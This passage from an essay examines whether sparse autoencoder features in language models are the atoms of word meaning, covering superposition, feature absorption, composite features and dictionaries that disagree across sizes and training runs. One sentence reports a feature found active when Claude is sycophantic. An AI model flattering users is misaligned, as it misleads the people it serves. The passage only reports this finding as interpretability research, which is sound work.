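- Cairo: (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure how far an activation points towards a city by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the city's direction and adding the results. If a text is about Paris alone, its activation is (1, 0), which scores 1 for Paris and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative scores with 0 gives the right answer. If the text is about Paris and Kyoto, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 for each of them and −1 for the third city. This identifies the right cities, but with scores of 0.5 instead of 1. If the text is about all three, the directions cancel out and the activation doesn't show that the text is about any of them.

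Superposition therefore works best when features are *sparse*, meaning that only a few are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off in small trained networks, where a nonlinear step removes the interference but shrinks the values that remain. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that such networks learn overlapping arrangements by themselves, including triangles like this one, though its authors were unsure how far this applies to real models.

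Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. In the example, the first number changes with all three cities, so it doesn't stand for any one of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a network with one middle layer, which may have thousands or even millions of units. Given an activation x, its first half computes a strength for each unit, and most of these strengths are zero. Its second half multiplies each unit's direction by its strength and adds up the results to produce a copy, x̂. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the quantity that training minimises, leaving aside a technical term, as:

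‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, f is the list of strengths, S(f) is a penalty such as their sum, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions limit the number of active units instead. The learned directions form the autoencoder's *dictionary*. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it, and often have another language model write the label.

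Reconstruction error alone would not identify the right parts. The three city directions add up to zero, so 1 × Paris and 2 × Paris + 1 × Kyoto + 1 × Cairo both rebuild the activation (1, 0) exactly. The second combination wrongly suggests that the text is partly about Kyoto and Cairo. Its strengths add up to 4 rather than 1, so the penalty favours the first. The penalty therefore identifies the right parts only if the sparsest combination reflects what the model is doing.

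### The case for building words from features

Researchers had found hints of such parts before sparse autoencoders. In Word2vec, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Grindrod considers a *feature composition view*, which extends this idea to all words. The meaning of "king" might consist of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might start with the vector for "lion", subtract *ferocious* and add *cuddly*.

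This view is compatible with holism, since every word might be related to every basic meaning. But its supporters have usually thought that each word is related to only some basic meanings. For example, *man* is part of the meaning of "bachelor" but unrelated to the meaning of "breakfast".

One argument that sparse features are the atoms of a model's meanings is that if adding features together reproduces an activation, those features must be its parts. Grindrod replies that printed words can be cut into strips, but the strips are not parts of what the words mean. Likewise, reconstructing an activation from features gives us information about the numbers that carry the content, but doesn't settle how the content itself divides into parts.

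The analogy leaves out two points in the features' favour: they respond to things people can describe, and changing them changes what the model writes. No strip of paper plays a comparable role in how people read. Grindrod cites work by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on prompts like "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". They traced how features for capitals and states, and then one for Texas, made the model more likely to answer "Austin".

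This is good evidence that some features affect what the model does, but a feature can do that without being part of a word's meaning. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. It might affect which adjectives Claude chooses, but flattery isn't part of what those adjectives mean. Grindrod also cites Chalmers's observation that many features pick out grammar, word endings or whole sentences.

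### "Growing" in *Moby-Dick*

Grindrod tests the view on a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*, in which Ishmael says what he does whenever he finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". The features come from an autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained on a transformer with a single layer. Only four were noticeably active at "growing":

| What the feature responds to | Strength (% of maximum) |
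|---|---|
| "grow", "grown" and related forms | 45.44 |
| Words that lead up to "me", "myself" or "I" | 15.02 |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Verbs about the body | 8.29 |

The strengths are percentages of a maximum, so they are not shares of the word's meaning and need not add up to 100. The features fit the sentence well, since Ishmael is talking about himself and his mouth, and the word is a form of "grow" that ends in "-ing".

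But people who break meanings into parts have hoped for a different kind of analysis. The first feature covers nearly all of what "growing" means, so it seems to repeat the whole word rather than isolate a part of its meaning. The other three describe the word's ending and surroundings. According to its automatic label, the first feature responds most strongly to literal increases in size or quantity, whereas "growing grim" means becoming grim. So even this feature may track the word "grow" more closely than its meaning here.

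Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. In most cases more features are active, and some are hard to interpret as part of the meaning.

Grindrod also drew 25 random features from the open model Gemma-2-2B, five from each of five layers. They included features for salt, roofs, air conditioning systems, sports injuries, the keyword "namespace" in computer code, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials. Few of these look like ingredients of other meanings. The sample is too small to rule out a few thousand basic features among the rest. But researchers have built dictionaries with up to 34 million features, far more than there are words, and an autoencoder that large does not have to find a small set of basic features.

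### What is left of "red" without colour

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended a view of this kind early in his career, later raised a more general difficulty for such views. If "bachelor" means *unmarried* and *man*, removing *man* leaves *unmarried*, which also applies to women. If "red" similarly means *colour* plus something that distinguishes red from other colours, removing *colour* leaves what Fodor called the residuum. It is hard to see what the residuum could apply to besides red things. But if it applies only to red things, it already suffices as the meaning of "red", and *colour* adds nothing.

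One can always subtract the direction for *colour* from the activation for "red" and get another vector, but that vector may not have a meaning. Features also come in degrees, so one can halve the strength of *royal* in "king". Grindrod asks what the result could mean, but doesn't endorse a solution.

Letting basic meanings contribute in degrees may help with another of Fodor's complaints, that philosophers have found hardly any successful definitions beyond "bachelor" and "vixen". The old definitions may have failed because they required each basic meaning to be either present or absent. This is a fair reply, but the view still needs features that look like basic meanings.

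### Features with holes in them

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that sparse autoencoders can miss the right features even when the model has them. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of various words. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on "short". A more specific feature for "short" activated instead.

The penalty explains why. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and have length 1, and the activation at "short" is their sum. A dictionary with both directions rebuilds the activation exactly with two strengths of 1, which total 2. If the second feature points along the sum instead, that feature alone rebuilds the activation exactly at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The specific feature has then *absorbed* the general one.

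Chanin and colleagues checked that the "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information. It pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active. Switching it off affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other feature, but the effect was no longer significant if they first removed the part that pointed towards "starts with S". They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested.

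Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

Large dictionaries also make *composite* features more likely. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features are enough to describe them, but every blue square activates two. In a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. Because training favours fewer active features, it can produce a "blue square" feature instead of "blue" and "square", even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

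Bussmann and colleagues reduced both problems by training nested dictionaries. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536, so a general feature can't depend on later ones to fill its gaps. On a first-letter test, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder that also used about 40 features at a time. The nested version explained slightly less of the variation in the activations, 70% compared with 72%.

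Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these flaws come from the training objective and are not fundamental, and their results support this for absorption. But repairing a general feature doesn't make it a basic meaning. Grindrod also looked at features from a nested dictionary, and the most general group included one for forms of "to be" and another for handling errors in a particular kind of code compilation.

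### Dictionaries that disagree

If features were the atoms of a model's meanings, a large enough dictionary should contain them all, and a larger one should add no new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes, using eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small and two trained on Gemma-2-2B.

They compared a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 features with one of 1,536 and counted 657 features in the larger one as new, because nothing in the smaller one pointed in a similar direction. One of the new features responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. The larger dictionary's other 879 features overlapped with features in the smaller one. Some resembled several of those features at once, which suggested that they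 were composites.

To break composites down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It rebuilt the feature for Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. They tested these breakdowns by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asking which of five features the parts came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

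Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Grindrod declines to rely on this conclusion, describing the evidence as coming from just two autoencoders. The comparison of sizes in fact covered ten autoencoders, though from only two language models, both small.

A direction can have parts even if its meaning has none, just as a printed word can. An atomist can therefore accept that the Einstein feature is divisible and still hold that the name has its referent independently of other words. The result is a problem mainly for the feature composition view, which requires the parts of the vector to match the parts of the meaning. One part, "starts with E", describes the name rather than the man. The others would fit Max Planck nearly as well, so if "Einstein" refers to Einstein, it isn't because he alone fits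 them. Kripke made the same kind of objection to descriptivism.

Dictionaries can contain different features even when they are the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model really uses.

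Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable features have weak effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Together, though, they reflect regions of activation space that do recur, much as two people can measure positions on the same floor using axes at different angles. This is the best recent evidence that the dictionaries track something real in the model, though the unstable features seem to track a region rather than a set of separate atoms.

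In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. In 200 training runs, the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly but never recovered the full set of true features. They also didn't merge features, as the usual account of absorption predicts they would. The learned directions typically had a cosine of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, below the 0.95 Plascencia required for recovery. The result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data almost perfectly without learning its true features, but not that this always happens. The runs covered only ten of 165 planned settings, and Chanin and colleagues recovered four independent features in a simpler experiment.

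### Discrete grammar and fuzzy meaning

A model may still have discrete parts. Boleda argues that language models combine two modes, one *near-discrete* and one distributed, and move between them as a task requires. She calls a model's processing near-discrete if a small part of the network is causally involved in a single linguistic construct. When researchers changed the activation of a single neuron in one translation system, its Spanish translation of "the interested parties" changed from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados", which is also grammatical but refers to political parties.

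Small groups of attention heads can also work together like a rule. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small identifies the names, removes the one that appears twice and outputs "Mary". Yet when researchers disabled some of these heads, others partly took over. Another study found that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small respond to several unrelated things. Boleda emphasises the other 10%, because specialised heads are not obviously necessary in a network that could spread everything across many heads.

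Boleda makes a convincing case that some things in a neural network are discrete, but it gives little support to the idea that word meanings have atoms. As she acknowledges, the evidence comes overwhelmingly from areas like grammar, where discrete rules have always worked well. She treats reference as largely discrete, but the evidence she reviews doesn't show that models have a discrete part for each referent.

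### Words and features in one network

Grindrod concludes that features should be placed alongside words in a single network of similarity, not treated as more basic than words. Templeton and colleagues found that features with related meanings lie close together, as words do, so the holistic account seems able to include features.

Grindrod points out that features are directions in a continuous space, so between any two lies a third, and the network would have infinitely many members. The more serious problem for the neighbour view is that if every direction counts, no feature has a nearest neighbour, just as no fraction comes immediately after one half. Grindrod answers that most directions don't mean anything. We shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or even between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features lie close together.

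That is plausible, but distances alone can't show which directions are meaningful, because meaningless directions have distances too. The theorist also has to look at what activates a direction or what effects it has, and an atomist can then suggest that these facts determine its content independently of its neighbours. A researcher could avoid an infinity of directions by including only the features in some dictionary, but then a word's neighbours would depend on which dictionary she chose.

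Grindrod also remarks that the method suggests atomism. Researchers fix the number of features in advance and label each one separately, which produces a flat list with little information about how the features are related. This is an accurate description of the method, but the model's meanings may not be organised that way. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, objects to labelling features in isolation and suggests, adapting Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. In small models, Smith found features that helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested a narrower interpretation.

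Absorption also counts against inferring atomism from the dictionary. The feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" because the larger dictionary had a separate feature for that name. So what each feature responds to depends partly on which other features are in the dictionary, even though the labels make them look independent.

### Looking for Paris in one place

A researcher looking for the state that stands for Paris might look for a Paris feature. A small dictionary may have only features for France and for capital cities. A larger one may have a Paris feature, but in a still larger one the Paris feature may be inactive whenever a text mentions the Louvre, because a Louvre feature has absorbed the information about Paris. If she watches only the Paris feature, she will wrongly conclude that the model isn't representing the city in those texts. So an inactive feature is weak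 evidence that the model isn't representing something, and switching off one feature may leave the same information active elsewhere.

There may also be no feature to find. In an example Smith borrows from Dennett's work on *tacit* representation, a chess program could always move its knights correctly because of many separate habits, without any state that stands for the rule. A model might likewise handle "Paris" correctly through many small mechanisms, without any single direction that represents it. Even an identifiable state may not be a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-2's features for the days of the week formed a circle.

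But mechanistic grounding doesn't require one feature per referent. The proposed experiment on "They met in Paris" would transplant a whole activation, so it doesn't depend on any dictionary of features. If it worked, researchers could identify the state that selects the referent by what it does, even if there were no unique way to divide that state into features.

Teleosemanticists have a further reason for caution. They hold that a state's content depends on its function, and a model's states get their functions from the model's own training. A feature's boundaries, however, come partly from the later training of the autoencoder, which penalizes using many features at once. If the Paris feature is inactive on text about the Louvre only because of that penalty, its inactivity doesn't reflect the function of any state in the model. Before treating the feature as the model's representation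 of Paris, a teleosemanticist would need evidence that the model's later layers use the feature's direction as a unit.
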